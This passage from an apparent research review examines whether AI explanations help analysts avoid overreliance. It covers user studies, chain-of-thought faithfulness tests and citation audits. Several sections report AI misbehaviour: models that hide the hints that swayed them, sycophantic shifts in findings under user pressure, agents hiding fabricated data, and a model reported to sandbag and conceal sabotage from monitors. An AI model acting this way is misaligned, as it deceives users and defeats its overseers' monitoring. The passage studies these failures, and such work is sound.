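Experts working with the AI were about 5 to 7 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, so they achieved complementary performance even with unreliable explanations. Non-experts improved far more, from under 10 percent accuracy alone to between 43 and 46 percent with the AI, mostly because the AI was better at identifying birds than they were. They remained below the AI's own accuracy of 50 percent.

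### When the explanation exposes the mistake

The best evidence that explanations can help comes from Vasconcelos and colleagues, who argue that people check advice when checking costs less than the mistake it might prevent. They asked online workers to find the exit from a maze with help from an AI system. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes the explanations, which made errors progressively easier to see:

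1. Written turn-by-turn directions.
2. The AI's route, drawn in red on the maze.
3. The same route, but stopping where it hit a wall.
4. The whole route, in red up to the wall and in blue beyond it.

The written directions did not reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty, because following them took about as much effort as solving the maze. Drawings made no difference on easy mazes, which people could solve unaided. On harder mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the drawing showed the route crossing a wall, and fewer still when the crossing was more obvious. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify an answer.

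Overreliance also fell when the researchers offered a bonus for correct solutions. In another experiment, workers could solve a maze alone for a set amount or accept less pay and get the AI's help. They valued the help more when the maze was harder, and valued a simple explanation more than a complicated one.

These experiments show that explanations do not inevitably lead to overreliance. However, the maze is a very favourable case. A route that crosses a wall is certainly wrong, anyone can see the crossing, and the drawing accurately shows the route the AI proposes. Casolin and colleagues also object that the experiments measured only overreliance and had no unaided first answer for comparison. An explanation could reduce overreliance by making people suspicious of all advice. That seems unlikely here, since only wrong routes cross walls, but it could easily happen with a vaguer warning.

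Some intelligence tasks are enough like mazes for this to be useful. If the airfield classifier drew a box around each aircraft it counted, the analyst could see within seconds that eight of the twelve boxes contained snowdrifts. A heat map of the same image wouldn't show her how many bombers the classifier had found in each bright patch. Nobody has an equivalent of the boxes for a forecast of whether a government will fall. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that developers have few techniques that make checking much less work than doing the task, and suggested building some.

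### Remedies and their costs

If people don't engage with explanations on their own, designers can make them do so. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing", which includes making people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's advice. It reduced overreliance, but Chen and colleagues report that people disliked the extra effort. If an analyst with 400 images in her queue has to count the bombers in each one first, the classifier no longer saves her any time and serves only as a second opinion.

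An analyst who makes her own judgment first has a position to defend, but she may still abandon it. The experts in the bird experiment all recorded their own answers before seeing any advice. When wrong advice came with three matching photographs, they still gave up 71 percent of their correct answers.

*Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a more radical change, in which the system gives evidence for and against the possibilities a person is considering instead of recommending an answer. This suits intelligence analysis well because analysts already have to weigh alternatives and defend their conclusions. It also removes the recommendation, which explanations tend to make more persuasive.

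A drawback of Miller's proposal is that the analyst has to weigh all the evidence herself. Where the system is more accurate than she is, withholding its answer also throws away useful information. In the used-car experiment, participants would have done better to copy every recommendation than to make up their own minds. Extra evidence can also increase overreliance. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Reingold, Shen and Talati in which this could happen when people who saw that AI models disagreed were also given an explanation of each model's prediction. Miller's proposal is therefore most attractive for judgments where nobody knows whether the system is better than the analyst, which includes many forecasts.

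Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, propose keeping the recommendation but changing the explanation according to how much the user trusts the system. They gave each layperson 30 science questions and each doctor 30 diagnostic cases. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's advice and its stated confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

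Trust affected whether people accepted the AI's advice. Doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise. The researchers therefore showed arguments for the AI's answer when trust was low and arguments against it when trust was high. At best, this reduced inappropriate reliance by 38 percent and improved accuracy by 20 percent. Forced pauses at moments of high trust also reduced overreliance, but pauses did not reduce underreliance.

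These effects are large, though "up to" figures describe the best result, not a typical one. The method also requires users to report their trust after every case, which few analysts would tolerate for long. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from behaviour instead, but their estimates were not accurate enough. Their participants could also adjust their trust to the system's record because they learned the right answer after every problem, which analysts seldom do.

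Another problem with choosing arguments by the user's trust is that trust is only indirectly related to whether the advice is right. Suppose the airfield analyst rightly distrusts the classifier this morning because it has snowed. If the tool responded to her low trust with arguments for its count, it could persuade her to drop that doubt.

### Pooled results

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, as Mishra and colleagues report. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations to the AI's predictions had no further effect.

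The two meta-analyses can sound contradictory because they compare people working with AI against different baselines. In the architecture experiment, people were right 61 percent of the time alone and 88 percent of the time with the AI's advice, a large improvement. But the advice was always right, so people with advice still did 12 points worse than the AI alone.

An average effect of zero is also consistent with some explanations being useful. The average could combine explanations that expose mistakes, like the coloured maze routes, with others that hide them, like the matching bird photographs. But it does rule out the assumption that adding an explanation to a system will generally make its users more accurate. A developer who claims that a particular explanation helps with a task should have to show this on that task, and report separately how often users follow right and wrong advice.

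Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison is harder for an intelligence agency to use because the agency first has to know whether the analyst or the system performs better, and it may not have scored either one's forecasts.

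## Experiments on language-model assistants

An assistant built on a language model usually follows its answer with reasons, even when the user has not asked for them. The answer and the reasons are in the same fluent prose, and the user can question both. Language models also wrote the explanations in some of the experiments above, but participants could look at the car or the building themselves. A user who asks a factual question may have only the assistant's prose to go on.

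The experiments below used language models from 2024 or earlier, so the error rates they report are out of date. Their findings on how people react to a confident paragraph are more likely to hold for newer models, because those reactions depend more on the people than on the model.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Each answer appeared alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. The researchers generated the text with GPT-4o and the links with Perplexity, a search engine running on the same model. They preregistered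 their design and analysis.

The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with Theta's. The last two columns, calculated from these results, give the share of final answers that were right in the experiment and the share that would have been right if Theta had been correct 90 percent of the time and people had behaved the same way.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Final answers right | If Theta were 90% accurate |
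|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but the researchers reported no significant difference between the two increases, and agreement with wrong answers had less room to rise. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, so they helped people tell the two apart.

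The first row looks odd because people believed Theta more when it was wrong. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of an earlier group could answer, so the wrong answer was often the more plausible one. This makes the experiment a hard test, and its overall accuracy figures are a poor guide to ordinary use. The last column also shows why the results don't support giving links without reasons as a general rule. Sources alone worked best with an assistant that was right half the time, but above about 57 percent accuracy, sources and reasons together do better, because people then lose more by doubting right answers than they gain by catching wrong ones.

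People clicked on a link in about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never clicked. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but didn't open them. Those who clicked may have been more careful people. They still answered incorrectly most of the time, although the linked pages were real and mostly accurate.

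Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer they were meant to support. In the Brazil example, Theta answered "yes" and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. People agreed with 70 percent of the wrong answers that had a contradictory explanation and 83 percent of those that had a consistent one. The contradictions occurred by chance in three questions, so something else about those questions could account for part of the gap. If contradictions do reduce agreement, better models that contradict themselves less often could make people more likely to accept the wrong answers that remain.

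Perhaps the most worrying result for anyone who reviews analysis by reading it is that people rated the justification in Theta's explained answers almost the same whether the answer was right or wrong, with averages of 5.52 and 5.51 on a seven-point scale. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Without an explanation or sources, 71 percent wanted to ask one about a right answer and 65 percent about a wrong one. With an explanation, both figures fell to about 28 percent.

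### Confidence on the page and in the model

A language model often has some internal indication that its answer may be wrong. For example, when it picks one of four answers, it assigns each a probability. Researchers with access can read these probabilities, but users normally see only the prose. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information reaches readers by asking 301 people to read a model's explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

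The researchers measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50 percent. The models' internal probabilities scored 75 to 78 percent, but people who read the ordinary explanations scored only 59 or 60 percent. The results were very similar for all three models, which suggests that the loss comes from how the explanations are written and read rather than from any one model.

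On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions weakens this finding. The researchers picked them to cover the whole range of model confidence, including many on which the models were unsure, so a reader who went by a model's usual performance would have overestimated it on this set.

A second set of experiments varied the length of the explanations and the confidence they expressed. The researchers told the models to write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and to give long reasons, short reasons or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their discrimination score was 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with only a statement of confidence,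 and the analysis favoured the conclusion that there was no real difference. Because this finding is about how readers respond to length, there is no obvious reason it would not apply to newer models.

People were also least confident when the model wrote "I am not sure" and most confident when it wrote "I am sure", even though these phrases came from an instruction and were not based on the model's own uncertainty.

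Tying the wording to the model's internal probabilities seems to help. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the responses whose wording already matched the model's internal confidence. With these responses, readers' confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. But on the multiple-choice questions, which readers also had to answer themselves, their accuracy did not improve. They could tell that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one, which is the difficulty Blake had in Fok and Weld's example.

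### Good arguments for false conclusions

Kim and colleagues produced the explanations for wrong answers by asking GPT-4o why the wrong answer was correct. Readers rated these explanations as highly as the explanations for correct answers.

In a preregistered experiment with 1,192 participants, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest explanations did, and more than deceptive verdicts without any explanation. One plausible reason is that an honest explanation is limited to the available facts, which may be dull or incomplete, while a deceptive one can include whatever best fits its conclusion.

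This can matter in analysis even when no hostile service is involved. An analyst who has already decided that a convoy was carrying missiles might ask an assistant to strengthen that section of her paper. The assistant will probably return a better argument whether or not the convoy was carrying missiles. Her reviewer then reads a better-argued paper that contains no new evidence.

### Questioning the assistant

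Conversation should help, because users can ask questions to look for the weak points in an answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants accepted it in nine of them. They then answered the same questions again with suggested prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong".

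Participants gave the same final answer as before in 44 of 47 cases. In two of the other three, ChatGPT had simply given the right answer the second time. Participants' confidence still rose in 19 cases and fell in only eight. The sample is tiny and everyone did the prompted round second, so the study can't measure the effect of questioning, but it does show that a conversation can leave people more confident in an answer without changing it.

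Nine of the 16 also thought ChatGPT's responses described, at least to some extent, how it had reached its answers. An analyst who believes this will treat a follow-up question as a way to inspect the system's reasoning, when the reply may only be more text supporting the answer.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a larger test, in which 306 people judged ten loan applications alone and then again after seeing an AI system's advice. The advice came from a conventional classifier that was right on seven of the ten. One group got only the advice. A second could also browse five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, such as which facts about the applicant mattered most and what would have changed the verdict. A third got the same explanations through a scripted chatbot, and a fourth used a version that also steered them back to the facts they had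 relied on in their first judgment. The fifth group could type any question to a chatbot running on GPT-4, which chose an explanation and put it into words.

The published results give each group's accuracy and how often its final decisions agreed with the advice. Because there were only two possible decisions and seven in ten pieces of advice were right, these figures are enough to calculate how often people agreed with right and wrong advice separately. If *a* is the share of right advice they agreed with and *b* is the share of wrong advice, agreement is 0.7*a* + 0.3*b* and accuracy is 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *b*), so agreement minus accuracy is 0.6*b* − 0.3. For the GPT-4 group, this difference is 0.89 − 0.63 = 0.26, so *b* is 0.56 / 0.6, meaning the group agreed with 93 percent of the wrong advice. Rounding in the published figures could shift the results by about two percentage points.

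| Help | Agreed with right advice | Agreed with wrong advice | Final decisions right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 76% | 70% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chatbot | 90% | 87% | 67% | 52 min |
| Scripted chatbot, steered | 85% | 85% | 64% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 87% | 93% | 63% | 62 min |

Every form of explanation raised agreement with wrong advice by at least 15 points, and the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. People with the GPT-4 chatbot spent nearly three times as long as people with no explanation and were about as accurate. They were also the only group that agreed with wrong advice more than with right advice.

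Relative self-reliance, the researchers' own measure of holding firm against wrong advice, was 57 percent with advice only, 29 percent with the dashboard and 11 percent with the GPT-4 chatbot. The difference between the dashboard and the GPT-4 chatbot was statistically significant. The rates for the scripted chatbots were 23 and 26 percent, and the paper reports no significant difference between them and the GPT-4 version. This is good evidence that the language model made overreliance worse than a dashboard did, but only suggestive evidence that it made it worse than a simpler chatbot did. Only three of the ten pieces of advice were wrong, so each person contributed at most three cases to this measure.

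The steered chatbot, which was based partly on Miller's proposal, didn't reduce overreliance. But it still included the AI's recommendation, which Miller would remove, so his full proposal was not tested here.

### Was it an illusion of understanding?

He and colleagues conjecture that the interfaces gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, and that the more fluent GPT-4 chatbot strengthened it. Some of their results are consistent with this. People who said that the explanations had improved their grasp of the important features were less likely to keep their own answers when those were right (a correlation of −0.29). A more objective test compared the three features each person considered most important with the ones that had most influenced the classifier, and the GPT-4 group did significantly worse on it than the other groups that received explanations.

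Other results fit badly with the idea that an illusion of understanding drove the extra overreliance, which would predict that the GPT-4 group felt especially well informed. That group did not rate the explanations significantly clearer, more complete or more useful than the other groups did, and it reported slightly lower trust than the other groups with explanations, though that difference could be chance. Scores on the objective test also had almost the same correlation with holding firm (−0.30) as felt improvement did, so people who really understood the features gave up their right answers just as readily as people who only thought they did. However, the test partly measures agreement with the classifier, since someone who has adopted its priorities will name the same features.

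More mundane factors may also explain the result. The GPT-4 group spent an hour on ten loans and may have been tired. They saw less of the classifier's overall behaviour, because they consulted the only explanation of how a feature affects decisions in general about four times each, compared with 13 or 14 times for users of the scripted chatbots. Some asked the chatbot for its opinion of the applicant, which could lead it to endorse the same advice again. The researchers also added this group after registering the study.

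The conjecture is reasonable, but nobody measured the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil's method would measure it: participants would rate how well they understand the classifier, try to explain how it works, and then rate their understanding again. If the conjecture is right, the people whose ratings fall the most should be those who accepted the most wrong advice.

### Evidence next to the verdict

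If links help but few people open them, one remedy is to put the evidence on the same screen. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) did this with 208 people and eight claims from fact-checking websites. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model that anyone can download, labelled each claim true or false and was right on half of them. All participants saw the model's verdict and a certainty score, and could open two evidence documents with a click. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, and another got an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. Participants then chose between using the model's verdict and doing more research.

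| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Difference | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points | 55% |

People in this experiment were far better at telling right answers from wrong ones than those in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and explanations made no significant difference to how well they did so. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document. Explanations led people to read less of the evidence, as if they served as a summary, but this did no measurable harm. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations that quote the evidence may be safer than free-standing arguments, because readers can see when an explanation doesn't match the evidence it quotes.

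Some of the improvement probably comes from letting participants choose "do more research", which required no extra work and didn't commit them to an answer. Kim and colleagues' participants had to pick an answer. In an agency, more research may take an afternoon, so an analyst with a deadline will choose it less often. The first version of the task asked whether the claim was true, but the researchers changed it after early testers concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI. This was sensible of the testers, since two short documents contained everything relevant.

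Analysts rarely have that luxury, and the experiment left out the two hardest parts of their job. Participants had no reason to wonder what the system had failed to retrieve. They were also told to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable, and did not know who had written them. Many disliked not knowing and tried to guess the source from the style. Some gave more credit to documents with statistics, though statistics are also easy to fabricate.

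The researchers calculated the certainty score from how evenly the model's probabilities were spread, so it wasn't the probability of the verdict. One display read "False" with 31 percent certainty, which many readers would wrongly take to mean that the claim was probably true. The paper also reports that people who trusted the AI more followed it more overall, but followed it less within each of the three groups. Random assignment makes that combination hard to believe, and one of the two results may be a mistake. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints the same experiment, so the paper and the thesis count as one result.

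### Logs of an agent's actions

All these experiments concern a single answer that a person can read in a minute or two. An agent may search and read for dozens of steps before it writes anything, and it may make a mistake in a step that the final text doesn't mention. Kim and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to the automation of tasks. The argument below about what a log of such work should contain is therefore an extrapolation from these experiments.

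Suppose an analyst asks an agent whether a certain ship delivered missiles to a port in the spring, and the agent reports that it found no sign of a delivery. No quoted passage can verify an absence, so the analyst has to judge the search itself.

| Entry | Example | What the analyst can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Searches made | The ship's current name, March to May | The agent never tried the ship's former name |
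| Sources opened | 25 reports, three of them only to the first page | Which reports it could have drawn on, and how much of each |
| Sources passed over | 275 other results, with their titles | Whether it skipped a report that she would have read |
| Changes of plan | Dropped the port's customs records after an error message | The answer covers less than she asked for |

The software that runs the agent can record the first three automatically, along with the error message and the fact that the agent didn't go back to the customs records. But the language model writes the agent's stated reason for moving on, and like any other verbal rationale, it may not be the real one. A good log would clearly separate what the software recorded from what the model wrote. If the analyst reads only the agent's own summary of the search, she again has only the model's prose to judge.

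A complete log is harder to check. If five of the 275 reports that the agent passed over were important and the analyst checked 20 at random, she would have about a 32 percent chance of finding at least one of them. She would do better to check the agent's searches, because a single missing name could explain why it passed over all five. Logs should therefore start with the entries most likely to matter, such as searches that returned nothing, sources that the agent opened but didn't cite, and parts of the task it gave up. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest that software should detect and highlight contradictions in single answers.

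A long log could also reassure people who don't read it. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In Kim and colleagues' study, links raised participants' confidence, though most participants never opened one. An analyst who sees that an agent ran 40 searches and opened 25 reports may conclude that it was thorough. To find out whether logs have this effect, researchers could plant a known omission in an agent's work, such as the ship's former name, and compare how many analysts notice it when given the full log, a short list of exceptions or no log.

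## Tests of whether models' explanations are true

In Kim and colleagues' study, most of the people who questioned ChatGPT thought its responses described, at least to some extent, how it had reached its answers. To check whether they were right, researchers can experiment on the models, without any users, and test whether an explanation is faithful to the process that produced the output, as NIST's third principle requires.

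Researchers usually look for inconsistencies in a model's behaviour because its internal computation is hard to interpret directly, according to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). Some inconsistencies appear even when the prompt isn't designed to mislead the model. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether one missile test came before another, and yes again when asked the reverse. If it supports each answer with a plausible list of dates, the dates probably didn't produce both answers, and a general tendency to answer yes would explain them better.

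### The hint test

In the most common test, researchers add a hint to a question. Suppose a model has to identify a vehicle from a written description and four options, and it picks the fuel truck. Researchers ask again, adding that a senior analyst believes the vehicle is a missile launcher, and the model picks the launcher. Nothing else in the question has changed, so the hint very probably changed the answer. If the model's explanation discusses axles and wheelbase but not the senior analyst, the explanation is unfaithful.

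The faithfulness rate is the share of explanations that acknowledge the hint, counting only cases in which the answer moved to the hinted option. If a hint moves 40 out of 100 answers and 10 of those 40 explanations mention it, the rate is 25 percent. The other 30 explanations don't mention the hint, so 30 percent of all answers have an undisclosed influence. A model that rarely follows hints could have the same 25 percent rate and mislead its users much less often.

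*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this approach in 2023. They biased prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority, and found that the bias influenced models' answers without appearing in the models' step-by-step reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions for two reasoning models, which write out a long "chain of thought" before answering. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

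### Newer models and disagreeing judges

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Two automated methods judged the explanations. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other accepted any explanation containing certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

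| What the hint claimed | Answers it moved | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
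| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude's overall figure was 69.7 percent. Individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, and a model's size was a poor predictor of its score. These results aren't good evidence that models have become more faithful since 2025, because Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 percent on Young's hints, nearly double its earlier result.

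The choice of judge matters almost as much as the choice of model. The two methods give very different results for the professor hint, which may be because an explanation passes the keyword test if it mentions the professor but then gives chemistry as the reason for its answer. This hint is also the closest to an analyst's situation, since assistants will often see a senior colleague's opinion.

The test can also count chance matches as influence. Adding almost any sentence to a question can change a model's answer, and some of the new answers will match the hint by chance. Young's sixth hint, which only moved the target answer to the top of the list, shifted 186 answers, so chance probably doesn't account for many more than that per hint. But if 186 of the 650 cases in the first row were due to chance, the 231 acknowledgments came from the 464 cases of real influence, and the rate rises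 from 36 to 50 percent. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by asking open-ended questions, on which a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

Young found that models acknowledged the hint more often in the chain of thought than in the final answer. Separate keyword searches found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of chains of thought and 28.6 percent of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, but it may be missing because the final answer to a multiple-choice question is short and omits most of the reasoning. In either case, an analyst whose tool shows only the final answer will seldom learn about the hint.

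*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares the reasoning a model gave for opposite answers to the same item. These texts were 96 percent as similar to each other as texts supporting the same answer, and GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed significantly. Similarity is a crude measure because a single "not" can reverse an argument, but the result suggests that much of the text would have been the same whatever the answer.

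### Influences in the files

An analyst can remember what she typed, but she may not know what is in the files her assistant opens. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 downloadable models on text from both places. In one scenario, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model receives text indicating that its user is liberal or conservative. The text either states this in a summary or leaves the model to infer it from emails or browsing history. The same text appears either in the user's message or in the result of a simulated file search.

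The researchers counted how often a model's reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer when the answer matched the user's preference. This was less common in all 15 models when the preference came from the file search, and also when the model had to infer it. Matching answers with no such decision in the reasoning were 3 to 21 percentage points more common with the file search.

Coincidence may account for part of this gap. Each preference had only two sides, so a model that ignored the cue would still have matched the preference in some cases, and it would have had no decision to follow the cue to record. The researchers reduced this problem, but didn't eliminate it, by using only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue.

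Instructing models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source was an unreliable remedy. It narrowed the gap on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven models where it narrowed, this was mostly because the models more often tailored answers to the user's own message without disclosing it.

Gema and colleagues also asked a second model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailored answers. Given one tailored and one untailored case, it scored the tailored one higher 71 to 73 percent of the time. Showing it the chain of thought along with the answer raised this rate by one or two percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the preference came from a file. A supervisor checking for undue influence may therefore learn little more from reading the reasoning than from the answer alone.

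OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone reading its chain of thought is less able to detect what it is doing. Astra is better able to control its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes concealed sabotage.

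These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall, and OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. The statement is still evidence against assuming that chains of thought will become more informative as models improve, especially since a company has little reason to exaggerate this kind of problem in its own product. It doesn't show that Astra's explanations of ordinary analysis are less faithful.

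### Keeping a conclusion under pressure

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested whether a model analysing data would change its findings because the user wanted a particular result. They invented five years of price records for 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. They built in gradual price rises of 7 to 10 percent in three of the six departments and none in the other three. The true average rise by the end was 4.17 percent. Because the increases were gradual, a competent analysis that averaged over the whole period after the merger would find about 2 percent.

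The researchers gave fourteen models the same data with one of three requests. The neutral request was to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. The other two began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices" and "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices", and asked the model to show this with the data. Most models handled each request in 30 separate runs. The researchers also repeated the experiment with the data relabelled as shop revenue.

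The models that were most accurate under the neutral request were often those whose estimates changed most under pressure. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all gave much lower estimates when the user wanted to find no effect. The effect of pressure is measured as the proportional drop in a model's average estimate, so a fall from 2 to 0.5 percent would be a 75 percent drop. Newer models tended to be more accurate and less stable, but a trend across 14 models is only modest evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and stability.

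A critic could object that "show that prices did not rise" is an instruction to argue a case, and that the models simply followed it. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful assistant could present the findings charitably, or add caveats, without changing the estimate. Their reply is convincing for anyone who will use the estimate as a finding.

The demand resembles the requirement in American law that finished intelligence be objective and independent of politics. An assistant that finds less evidence of a weapons programme because its user hopes there is none has failed in much the same way as an analyst who changes a judgment to please a minister. But the comparison is loose. The hospital data contained a correct answer, while a judgment about a government's intentions may have none that anyone can calculate, and Allen and Peterson don't claim that their result extends to unstructured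 judgments. Stability is also only part of objectivity, since a model that always reported the same wrong figure would score perfectly on stability. And agencies sometimes have good reason to ask for a one-sided case, such as when a devil's advocate challenges the main judgment.

Allen and Peterson recommend asking the same question in neutral, confirming and disconfirming wording. An analyst could do this in fresh sessions within minutes. If the estimate changes with the wording, something other than the evidence is affecting it, even if the model gives a plausible account of its methods each time.

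Pressure to finish a task can also make a model less likely to disclose that it made up data, even when it hardly changes how often the model does so. In one task in *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), AI agents had to complete a study although the data were missing. They made up data in 36 of 63 runs when the instructions discouraged stopping or reporting failure, and in 35 of 63 without that pressure. But they hid the fabrication in about 13 runs with the pressure and two without it.

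### Whether a citation supports the claim

An analyst can check a cited passage without knowing how the model produced its answer. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, which concerns health information, separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose.

Software can largely settle whether a cited source exists. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that 3 to 13 percent of the web addresses cited by ten systems were dead and had no copy in a large internet archive. This suggests that most of them never existed, though a few may have been real pages that the archive missed. When three newer models could test their own links, the share of broken links fell below 1 percent.

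A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 12,175 cited statements in Google's AI-written answers to medical questions and concluded that the cited text did not adequately support around half of them. Nearly 5,000 other factual statements had no citation. In an August 2025 audit, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that 12.5 percent of the relevant statements from GPT-5's deep research mode were not supported by any listed source. The figure for Perplexity's equivalent was 97.5 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the audit's finding that 58 percent of Perplexity's citations were accurate.

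Measured rates of unsupported citations also depend on who or what does the checking. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports rates of about 3 percent with lenient automated checking and 14 to 18 percent with strict checking of the same outputs. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's answer tool, used two checkers on 2,000 claims. Both flagged the same 8.7 percent of claims, and at least one flagged 31.1 percent. An agency given a supplier's figure for unsupported citations should therefore ask which checker produced it and have analysts check a sample by hand.

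Even an accurate citation may not show where a claim came from. According to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), assistants' answers mix cited pages, search results they don't cite and knowledge from training. An answer with accurate citations can also be one-sided. When Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested research tools on debate questions, between 55 and 95 percent of the answers contained no statement supporting one of the two sides. Some of the questions were leading, such as one asking why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, but analysts ask leading questions too.

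### What an unfaithful argument is worth

A model's stated reasoning is a claim to be tested rather than a record of how it reached its answer. An analyst who suspects that her own opinion influenced an assistant's answer can test this by removing the opinion from her request and asking again in a fresh session, ideally several times. If she instead asks the assistant whether it was influenced, its reply will only be another claim to test.

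Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful. Faithfulness matters little to a reviewer who can check every premise and see that the conclusion follows. The validity of a proof, for example, doesn't depend on how the mathematician came to believe the theorem. In the surveillance example, the red lights were usable evidence even though the assistant had relied on the file's label. Young cites a related argument by Baker and colleagues that chains of thought can be informative for monitoring even when they are unfaithful.

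Most intelligence judgments, however, rest on a balance of evidence rather than proof, and the weight of each item depends partly on how it was selected. Suppose ten independent reports bear on whether a convoy carried missiles. Each has a 70 percent chance of pointing to missiles if the convoy carried them and a 30 percent chance if it didn't. Before reading any, the analyst thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. Her assistant then accurately quotes three of the reports, all of which point to missiles.

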